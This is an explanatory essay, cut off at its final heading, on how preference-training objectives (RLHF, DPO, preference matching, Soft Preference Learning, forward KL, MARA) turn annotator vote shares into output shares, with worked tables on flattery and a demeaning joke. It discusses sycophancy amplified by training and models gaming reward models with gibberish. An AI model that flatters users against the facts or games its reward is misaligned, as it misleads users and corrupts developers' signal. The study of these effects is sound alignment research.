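# Do diversity-preserving alignment objectives dilute or keep alive the biases in human preference data?

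## How human preferences train a model, and what counts as a bias

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot that uses human judgments to shape its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones they picked. This is convenient because nobody has to define a good answer, but it also means the model can learn to produce whatever sways people's choices, including flattery and length.

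Suppose that 60% of annotators (the people who compare the answers) prefer an answer that flatters the user to a plain one, and that 10% enjoy a demeaning joke that the other 90% would rather not see. Standard training pushes the model toward the highest-scoring answers, so it can make nearly every answer flattering and almost eliminate the joke. Diversity-preserving objectives keep a broader spread of answers. One kind, preference matching, is designed to give each answer the probability implied by annotators' preferences. Here that would mean flattery about 60% of the time and the joke about 10% of the time, and it is not obvious that either result is desirable.

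### The training pipeline

The usual way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The tuned model served as the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI converted each ranking into pairwise comparisons. It used these to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language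 model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

Left to itself, that last step would chase the score anywhere, including into gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. So developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model:

average reward − β × (distance between policy and reference model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimization.

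In the Anthropic project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatting with the model saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred it, but Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, including ties, and weighted the rest equally, so the data did not distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. Preference data are still in use, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text used in reinforcement learning.

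To get from votes to scores, developers nearly always rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The odds that an annotator chooses A over B equal the exponential of the score gap. If 80% of annotators choose A and 20% choose B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. The flattering answer, which 60% chose, scores only 0.41 above the plain one. The answer with the demeaning joke, which 10% chose, scores about 2.20 below the alternative. Adding 5 to every score would not change these odds, because they depend only on the gaps.

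People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces such cycles to people judging different pairs on different attributes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the data contain the share of choices that went each way on each pair. It also shows that when no scores reproduce those shares exactly, training finds the scores that come closest, giving more weight to frequently compared pairs. The reward model is best thought of as a compressed record of vote shares that leaves out why people voted as they did.

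There is also a route with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the penalized objective above ties each possible reward function to one best policy, and that the relation runs backwards as well. Given a policy, one can read off the reward that it would be optimal for:

r(answer) = β × ln(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

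The constant is hard to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore substitutes this expression for the reward into the formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, but it learns from the same annotator comparisons, makes the same assumption and aims for the same optimum.

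### What a split vote can mean

For the purpose of judging these objectives, a bias is a preference for a feature that does not make the answer better for the person who asked. Such features rarely occur alone. Longer answers, for example, often contain more information, so preferring them may be sensible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers to magnify one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the substance the same. They then had each answer rewritten once more to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair showed the marks of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. If the rewriting did keep the content fixed, any preference that remains is hard to attribute to content.

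Ordinary preference data come without such controls, and four rather different things produce split votes in them.

Independent error comes from misclicks, hurried reading, and coin tosses between two answers that seem equally good. It favors neither answer, so it pulls every vote toward 50/50. It could account for all of the 10% of votes for the demeaning joke, since the data would look the same if nobody liked the joke but annotators chose it by mistake one time in ten.

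A bias is shared when most annotators favor the same irrelevant feature. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Hiring more annotators of the same sort would have measured this mistake more precisely without correcting it.

With a contested bias, groups of annotators have opposite preferences about an irrelevant feature. For example, some may favor bullet points and others plain paragraphs, regardless of which suits the question. Their votes partly cancel, so the average can look neutral even when almost no individual annotator is.

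People's preferences can also differ because their values differ, not because someone made a mistake that a more careful reading would fix. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy.

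A label does not show which of these produced it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when annotators are anonymous and must choose one side, the data determine the overall share choosing each side and nothing else about the disagreement. For example, at least three different crowds would produce the 60/40 vote for flattery. The numbers below follow from the paper's model, in which people without a preference choose either side with equal probability and answer independently when asked again.

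| The crowd behind the 60/40 vote | Same person changes sides when asked again | "No preference" answers, if the form allows them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing flattery 60% of the time | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose flattery, 40% never do | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose flattery, 80% have no preference and guess | 40% | 80% |

Two different annotators disagree 48% of the time in all three crowds, so a developer can't distinguish the crowds by counting disagreements between people. Asking the same people twice helps, and so does letting them abstain. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs the two methods together to identify both the lasting disagreement and the hidden indifference.

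Repeating a question to an annotator does not settle the hardest distinction, which is between a bias and a value. A steady taste for flattery and a steady political conviction will both produce consistent answers. So will a misunderstanding. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so each will be consistent while measuring something different. Statistics can inform the decision about whether a consistent leaning is a bias or a value, but someone still has to judge what the answer is for.

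The disagreement rates that people usually quote for real preference data show that disagreement was common, but not what caused it or how much of it was error. The rates all date from 2022, and they are often quoted a little inaccurately. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give rates of 37% and 23% for trained labelers but attribute them to the wrong papers. The 37% comes from Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The 23% comes from OpenAI and is for a group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. Among those who had, Ouyang and colleagues found 27%.

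Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the 37% is random noise. If so, favoring the majority helps somewhat, because it cancels out random mistakes as a vote would. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, reached nearly the opposite view after reading disputed pairs from two datasets. Differences in verbosity contributed to 38% of the disputes in one dataset and 44% in the other, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the answers, and a dispute could have several causes. This is decent evidence that disagreement is not all noise, but it is probably weaker than it looks. Before the analysis, they excluded pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, which is where one would expect random choices. They also inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators.

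Repeat judgments test this more directly, but they are scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people contradict their own earlier choices about a third of the time, much of the 23% to 37% disagreement between people could be wavering or indifference. The study was small and used a different task, so its result is a reason to collect more repeat judgments, not yet an estimate of how much disagreement they would explain. Inconsistent judgments also don't always average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

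### Diversity in labels, in rewards and in outputs

"Diversity" can refer to the labelers, the scores, or the finished model's answers, and more diversity in one does not necessarily lead to more in the next.

Diversity in the labels depends on who compares the answers and whether the dataset keeps their separate votes. PRISM, a dataset that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites, drew on 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Early commercial data were much narrower. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

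An ordinary reward model reduces people's preferences to a single score for each answer, which can hide disagreement. In principle, it can represent a 60/40 split as a small gap between two answers' scores, though it cannot record who preferred which answer. In practice, it may lose the split too. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual vote, the models still gave disputed pairs score gaps similar to those of pairs on which people agreed. Replacing the single score with a distribution of scores for each answer improved detection of disputed pairs by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

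Output diversity is the variety a user would see after asking the same thing many times. When Slocum and colleagues repeatedly asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, it kept giving the doctor the same name. A developer can increase this variety without new annotators by adding a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, with the bonus's strength set by the entropy weight, α. Conversely, *Hidden Consensus* warns that a project can carefully gather plural judgments and then train the model toward one selected answer. Most diversity-preserving objectives act on the outputs, so they cannot restore a viewpoint that the annotators never held or that the reward model has already lost.

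### Three baselines for measuring a bias

Whether training has made a bias worse depends on the rate one compares with, and researchers use at least three.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares the trained model with the reference model to see whether preference training raises the rate of sycophancy, defined as agreement with a false belief that the user has signaled. This comparison is the natural test of what training did, but it gives little evidence about whether the reference model's rate was acceptable or whether annotators wanted the change.

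Xiao and colleagues compare the model's preferences with the annotators'. If people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and the model by 90% to 10%, the extra 20 points come from the algorithm. For comparing objectives, amplification should mean this kind of excess, where a feature appears more often in the model's answers than the annotators' preference for it would imply. Shapira and colleagues use the word for an increase over the reference model, so two papers can disagree about whether a bias was amplified while agreeing on the facts. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compare with human preferences, but at an earlier step, by counting how often the reward model's choice between two answers differs from the human majority's.

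The remaining baseline is a rate that someone has judged to be right. In the clearest case for it, Rafailov and colleagues argue that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers put such targets in writing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's document on how its models should behave. One of the document's rules, listed by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "Don't be sycophantic", which applies no matter how many annotators enjoy being flattered.

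The same model can look good on one of these measures and bad on another. Suppose the reference model flatters in 30% of its answers, annotators prefer flattery 60% of the time, the developer wants none, and the trained model flatters in 50% of its answers. The trained model's rate is then 20 points above the reference model's, 10 points below the annotators', and 50 points above the developer's target. Most people would accept a target near zero for flattery, but no such target exists for the income survey, where the best available yardstick may be the annotators' own shares or those of a wider public.

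## How training objectives turn shares of annotators into shares of outputs

If 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, a model that exactly optimizes the objective in the previous section could give that answer 60%, 98% or 27% of the time, depending on the version of the objective.

### The optimum of standard training

The KL divergence in the standard objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(policy ÷ reference). The whole objective is therefore the policy's average of

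reward − β × ln(policy ÷ reference)

Taking −β outside turns this into

−β × average of [ln(policy) − ln(reference × exp(reward ÷ β))]

The average of the bracket is almost a KL divergence in its own right, between the policy and reference × exp(reward ÷ β). The second of these becomes a proper probability distribution once one divides it by its total over all answers, Z. Dividing by Z only adds a constant that the policy cannot change. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing the divergence from that distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimum is

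policy = reference × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) recommends viewing training as matching a target distribution and treating reward collection as secondary. This view is useful in practice because one can work out the target with a calculator before training anything.

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels, and the policy's odds are the reference model's odds times exp(score gap ÷ β). Since exp(score gap) is the annotators' odds, a share p of annotators preferring A gives

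policy odds = reference odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

The annotators' odds go to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means the 10th to the 100th power. With a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimum looks like this:

| Annotators who prefer A | Policy gives A at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
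| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, an answer that 20% of annotators preferred appears in about one in a million outputs. The demeaning joke, which 10% preferred, would appear in about one in 3.5 billion.

These figures assume that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the result unchanged, so a value of β means little without the reward scale. The figures also describe the end point of perfect training, but real training usually stops earlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same target.

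Setting β to 1 makes the policy's output shares match the annotators' shares only if the reference model favors neither answer. Suppose it favors B by 4 to 1 while 60% of annotators prefer A. The policy then gives A 94% of the time at β = 0.1 and 27% at β = 1. A larger β exaggerates the annotators' majority less, but it also gives the reference model more influence.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how abruptly a policy can switch between answers as β changes. In a small simulation, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had 1.0, but the reference model gave the first nearly seven times the probability of the second. The formula gives the two answers equal probability at β = 0.132, and the trained policy did switch from favoring the first to favoring the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

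### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Either a small β or a lopsided reference model can cause it. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of zero, multiplying by any reward leaves it at zero, however popular the answer would have been.

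They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, to see how lopsided reference models' probabilities are. The probability of one answer relative to the other was very often close to 0 or 1, while reward models' preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length cause this. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so if each extra token halves it, an answer 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

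But that comparison is between exact wordings, which probably overstates the problem for a user. Someone who asks for feedback a hundred times notices how many of the replies are flattering, and a flattering reply can be worded in thousands of ways. If all flattering answers have one score and all plain answers another, the odds formula also holds for the two types, with the reference model's total probability for each type replacing its probability for a single wording. Those totals may be far from both 0 and 1.

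Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching as the remedy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward). Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to any number of answers, this probability equals the share of annotators who would pick that answer as the best. Xiao and colleagues require this only for prompts without a single correct answer.

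They also show that essentially one objective has this optimum. Suppose training maximizes the policy's average of reward + R(π), where π is the probability the policy gives an answer and R is a function still to be found. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so reward + R(π) + π × R′(π) has to be the same for every answer. Matching requires π to be proportional to exp(reward), which is to say that reward = ln π + a constant. Substituting this gives

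R(π) + π × R′(π) = −ln π + a constant

The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂ ÷ π. The constant C₁ adds the same amount to every policy, and so does the last term, because each answer contributes π × C₂ ÷ π = C₂. That leaves −ln π, whose average is the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy bonuses and tuned their weight for performance, but preference matching requires a weight of exactly 1.

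The ordinary KL penalty fails this test because it also contains β × ln(reference), which differs from answer to answer. Replacing KL does not help if the replacement is one of the usual alternatives, which are other f-divergences, a family of measures built from the ratio of policy to reference probability for each answer. Under any f-divergence, the optimal policy has the form reference × g(reward), where g is an increasing function that depends on the divergence, so the reference model's probabilities still scale the result. Only for KL is g an exponential. With any other f-divergence, the optimal policy would not match the annotators' odds even if β were 1 and the reference model gave every answer the same probability.

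Xiao and colleagues tested a version that restricts matching to answers that are plausible under the reference model, because the unrestricted objective made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. For each test prompt, they sampled two answers and measured the divergence between the model's relative preference and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. Compared with standard training, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) on OPT-1.3B. These are the best results from three values of β for each model, and the smallest improvements were 13% and 19%.

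Even the smaller numbers call for caution. The matched Llama model in the headline comparison was less varied than the standard one, with a measured entropy of 0.79 against 1.05, although its training method is built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues think the restriction to plausible answers may be responsible. The matched model's answers were also longer, averaging 254 tokens against 108. Averages of 253 to 257 tokens recur across the experiments, which suggests a length limit. If most answers ran up to it, the two answers in a pair would be about equally long, their probabilities would be less lopsided, and the divergence could fall without the model having learned anything more about preferences. Testing pairs of equal length would settle this.

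Preference matching also, by definition, gives a type of answer more probability when there are more versions of it. Suppose there are two flattering answers and one plain one, and annotators prefer each flattering answer to the plain one by 60 to 40. Matching gives the three answers probabilities in the ratio 1.5 : 1.5 : 1, so the model flatters 75% of the time. Adding more ways to phrase the flattery raises its share further. The 60% in the earlier example is therefore correct for two individual answers but may be quite wrong for two types of answer. Keeping some weight on the reference model helps, because that model already divides its probability among different wordings.

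### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep that weight and make it adjustable. Their method starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs at once:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy term penalizes text to which the reference model assigns low probability, and the entropy term rewards variety. Standard training gives both terms the same weight, β, so a developer cannot increase the reward for variety without also increasing that penalty.

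*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same identity to prove that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", but only in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero. That probability could be one in a million, so the proof does not contradict anything above.

Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the two jobs separate weights:

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

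Here α is the total weight on entropy, including the part that an ordinary KL penalty already supplies. The derivation goes as before. Taking −α outside leaves the average of ln(policy) − (reward + β × ln(reference)) ÷ α, and the optimum is

policy ∝ reference^(β/α) × exp(reward ÷ α)

For two answers, the SPL policy's odds are the reference model's odds raised to the power β/α, multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/α. Setting α equal to β recovers standard training. Setting α to 1 leaves the annotators' odds unchanged, and a small β then weakens the reference model's influence. If β is also zero, SPL becomes preference matching. In the earlier example, where the reference model favors B by 4 to 1 and 60% of annotators prefer A, the policy chooses A 57% of the time with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

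A developer can also increase variety after training by raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities for each token, but odd choices then accumulate over a long answer. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole answers. It takes the probability that DPO would give each answer and raises it to the power β/α, so the answers keep the same ranking. Slocum and colleagues call α/β the global temperature.

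They compared the two approaches by training Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Anthropic's preference data and sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, giving nine comparisons. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO in all nine when DPO used ordinary temperature, and in six when DPO used sampling methods that discard improbable tokens. SPL's quality eventually declined at high global temperatures, but its text stayed mostly readable where ordinary temperature produced gibberish.

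A second experiment used math problems, where variety should help if many attempts can be made and checked. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's 128 attempts succeeded. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, SPL solved 58.3% at a global temperature of 1.1, but only 43.1% at 1.2. DPO solved 48.8%, or 54.1% at a slightly raised ordinary temperature. On medium problems DPO led SPL by 85.3% to 81.1%, and with a single attempt it led at every difficulty level. When Slocum and colleagues applied a sampling rule that excludes improbable tokens to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult set.

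They also tested calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO worsened the starting model's calibration, while SPL at higher global temperatures improved it with similar accuracy. In a test of political opinion, they generated 32 answers to each of 60 statements and had a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the statement. At a global temperature of 2, SPL's answers to a typical statement varied more than DPO's.

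This is decent evidence that SPL adds variety with less loss of quality than ordinary temperature, but much weaker evidence that it can give each view its proportional share. The experiments set β to 0.1, so a global temperature of 1.1 means α = 0.11. For a 60/40 vote and an even reference model, that lowers the majority answer's share from 98.3% to 97.6%. A global temperature of 2 lowers it to 88%. Proportional shares would need a temperature of 10, but Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at intermediate temperatures. SPL produced a wider spread of opinions in the political test, but they did not compare that spread with the opinions of any group of people.

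### Forward KL, reverse KL and MARA

Another common suggestion for keeping variety is to replace the usual KL penalty, reverse KL, with forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it heavily penalizes a policy that almost never gives an answer the reference model would give. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering".

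GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these labels mislead in preference training. They hold when one fits a simple shape to a complicated distribution. A single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks has to sit on one of them or straddle both. A language model is flexible enough to have many peaks, so what matters more is whether the target has them. Changing the penalty also changes the target. With forward KL it is

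policy = β × reference ÷ (Λ − reward)

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward. The top answer's denominator goes toward zero and its probability toward 1.

As β falls, however, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. With an even reference model, β = 0.1 and an 80/20 vote, the majority's answer gets 96.5% of outputs under forward KL and 99.9999% under reverse KL. With a 60/40 vote, it gets 89% and 98%. This gives some support to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which calls the choice of penalty a neglected key to reducing the loss of diversity when models train on checkable answers. Forward KL distorts the annotators' shares considerably less than reverse KL, but it still doesn't reproduce them.

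When two answers have equal rewards, both formulas leave them in the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model produces one answer 15 times as often as another with the same reward, so does the ideal trained model.

GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to even this out. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, MARA takes the good answer that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, and replaces the reward of every good answer with

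anchor's reward + β × ln(reference probability of anchor ÷ reference probability of answer)

MARA leaves the rewards of answers below the threshold unchanged. When the new reward is substituted into the reverse KL optimum, a good answer's own reference probability cancels, so every good answer is as probable as the anchor. Suppose two good answers both have a reward of 1, the reference model prefers the first by 4 to 1, and β is 0.1. MARA raises the second answer's reward to 1.14, which makes the two equally likely.

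To test it, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with full reward for either. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favored at the start. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split. In a second test, they trained a smaller Qwen model on real chat prompts and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to creative questions. The average was 3.88 with the standard method, 4.14 with MARA and reverse KL, and 4.62 with MARA and forward KL. The result for MARA with reverse KL is within the margin of error of the standard method's. A separate measure of how much the answers differed in meaning was about 0.19 for all three, below the untrained model's 0.22. MARA's advantage is much clearer when the good answers are easy to list, as in the first test.

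### Collapse beyond the target, and reward-proportional training

In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers had the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the model's original ratio. Unless Qwen already chose 1 almost every time before training, it collapsed further toward 1 than the optimum.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer one explanation for mode collapse. When training maximizes average reward, the size of the update to an answer depends on how often the policy already gives that answer. Of two equally good answers, the slightly more common one gains probability faster, which makes its next update larger still. A KL penalty pulls the model back toward a target where both answers survive, although the pull is weak when the penalty's weight, β, is very small. Their claim that collapse is inevitable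 is therefore too strong for training with a KL penalty.

Dymetman gives a different reason, which applies when a model cannot represent its target exactly. When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, the target as β approaches zero is the reference model with the wrong answers removed, which is reasonably diverse. But suppose one imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and otherwise keeps the target's variety, while another is right 98% of the time and gives a single answer in 88% of cases. At a small enough β, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Both explanations could be true, and the Qwen experiment does not distinguish between them.

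Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current frequency. This cancels the advantage that common answers have, and training converges to probabilities proportional to the answers' rewards. On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, the share of solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal problems and from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes.

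Inverse probability scaling is harder to apply to human preferences. Its result depends on the ratios between scores, but only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. For example, scores of 0.41 and 0 describe the same 60/40 vote as scores of 5.41 and 5. The method would give the first answer every time with 0.41 and 0, but 52% of the time with 5.41 and 5. Using exp(score) as the reward avoids this problem and makes the method another form of preference matching. The method also has to count how often each answer occurs, and two long chatbot replies are almost never identical, so a developer would first have to group replies into types.

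### What each objective matches

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Of the annotators, 50% would choose A as the best, 40% B and 10% C, while the reference model gives them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The formulas above then give these optima, with rounded figures:

| Objective | A | B | C | What the result matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | The annotators' top choice |
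| Standard, β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% | under 0.0001% | Mostly the top choice, with some pull from the reference |
| Standard, very large β | 20% | 60% | 20% | The reference |
| Right/wrong rewards with A and B right, very small β | 25% | 75% | 0% | The reference, among right answers |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 64% | 36% | 0.02% | A mixture |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 48% | 43% | 10% | Nearly the annotators' shares |
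| Preference matching | 50% | 40% | 10% | The annotators' shares |
| MARA with A and B above the threshold, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.0001% | An even spread over good answers |

Only preference matching and SPL (with α near 1 and a small β) keep C's share of outputs about equal to its share of annotators. That is desirable if C is a minority's considered opinion, but less desirable if it is a mistake that one annotator in ten made.

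Objectives that match the reference model also preserve variety, but that variety comes from the text the model was trained on before anyone compared answers. B remains common under these objectives because the reference model already produced it often.

With MARA, the outcome depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If the threshold includes A and B but not C, A and B appear equally often, although more annotators prefer A, and C almost never appears. If the developer lowers the threshold enough to include C, each answer makes up a third of outputs, and C's share of outputs is more than three times its share of annotators.

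## When a softer objective weakens a bias and when it keeps one alive

In the opening examples, 60% of annotators preferred a flattering answer to a plain one, and 10% preferred an answer with a demeaning joke. What training does with these votes also depends on the model's habits beforehand. Suppose the reference model flatters in 30% of its answers and makes the joke in 5%. If each case is a choice between two types of answer, the formulas for the optimum give these rates:

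| | Flattering answer | Demeaning joke |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 5% |
| Annotators who prefer it | 60% | 10% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 96% | 1 in 66 billion |
| Standard training, β = 1 | 39% | 0.6% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 58% | 7.6% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 10% |

Standard training at β = 0.1 produces flattery most often and the demeaning joke least often. Preference matching keeps flattery well below 96%, but one in ten of its answers contains the joke.

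### The majority threshold

Standard training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing a feature by the annotators' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β. This factor is above 1 when more than half of annotators prefer the feature and below 1 when fewer than half do. Training therefore makes a bias more common than in the reference model if a majority of annotators share it, and less common if only a minority do. β affects the size of the change but not its direction.

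A bias is amplified, instead, when the trained model shows it more often than annotators prefer it. The threshold for this can be a little above half, because training first has to make up for the feature's low starting rate in the reference model. At β = 0.1, flattery that starts at 30% is amplified once 52.4% of annotators prefer it, while a feature that starts at 5% needs 58%. Both thresholds approach 50% as β shrinks.

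Preference matching has no such threshold. It sets each feature's frequency to the share of annotators who prefer it, so a feature becomes more common whenever that share is higher than the reference model's rate. The joke's frequency doubles from 5% to 10%, even though nine in ten annotators would rather not see it. Standard training would reduce it to below 5% at any β.

A large β and matching can both be called "softer" than ordinary training, but a large β keeps the model close to the reference model, while matching moves it to the annotators' preferences. In the table, β = 1 looks better in both cases only because the reference model was less biased than the annotators. If the reference model had flattered in 80% of its answers, β = 1 would have produced 86% flattery, and matching would still have produced 60%. An intermediate β does not solve this. At about 0.32, standard training reproduces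 the annotators' 60% for flattery, but the model makes the joke in fewer than one answer in 10,000.

With more than two possible answers, the "majority" answer is the one with the highest Borda score, meaning the highest average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. An ideal Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by this score, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats preference training as a kind of election. Standard training raises the probability of high-scoring answers the most, relative to the reference model. A bland answer that does fairly well against every alternative can therefore gain more than an answer that would beat it in a direct vote.

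### When the biased answer is also worse

Annotators usually respond to quality and bias together. In the simplest version of this, the two add up, so that the flattering answer's score advantage is its flattery bonus minus the plain answer's lead in quality. A bonus of 1 would by itself persuade 73% of annotators to choose flattery, and a quality lead of 2 would by itself persuade 88% to choose the plain answer. With a reference model that favors neither, the share of flattering answers is:

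| Plain answer's quality lead | Flattery bonus | Preference matching | Standard training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | none | 38% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 99% |

Standard training makes the bias decisive when the bonus for flattery is larger than the plain answer's lead in quality, and irrelevant when it is smaller. When the plain answer is clearly better, standard training discards flattery despite the bonus, while matching still flatters more than a quarter of the time. When the two answers are close in quality, the bonus takes standard training from almost never flattering to almost always flattering. Matching never changes that sharply, but it always keeps some of the bias, because the bonus multiplies its odds of flattery by 2.7 however good the plain answer is.

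Which objective produces more flattery depends on how often the two answers are close in quality. Suppose the plain answer's quality lead varies evenly between 0 and 4 across a developer's prompts, and the flattery bonus is always 1. The matched model then flatters in 32% of its answers and the standard model in 25%. Without the bonus, the rates would have been 17% and 2%, so the bias adds more flattery under standard training (23 points against 15) even though the total is lower. The matched model also loses about three times as much quality, because it sometimes flatters when the plain answer is far better, while the standard model flatters only when the difference is small. If the two answers were nearly equal in quality on most prompts, the matched model would flatter less than the standard one.

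### The denoising argument

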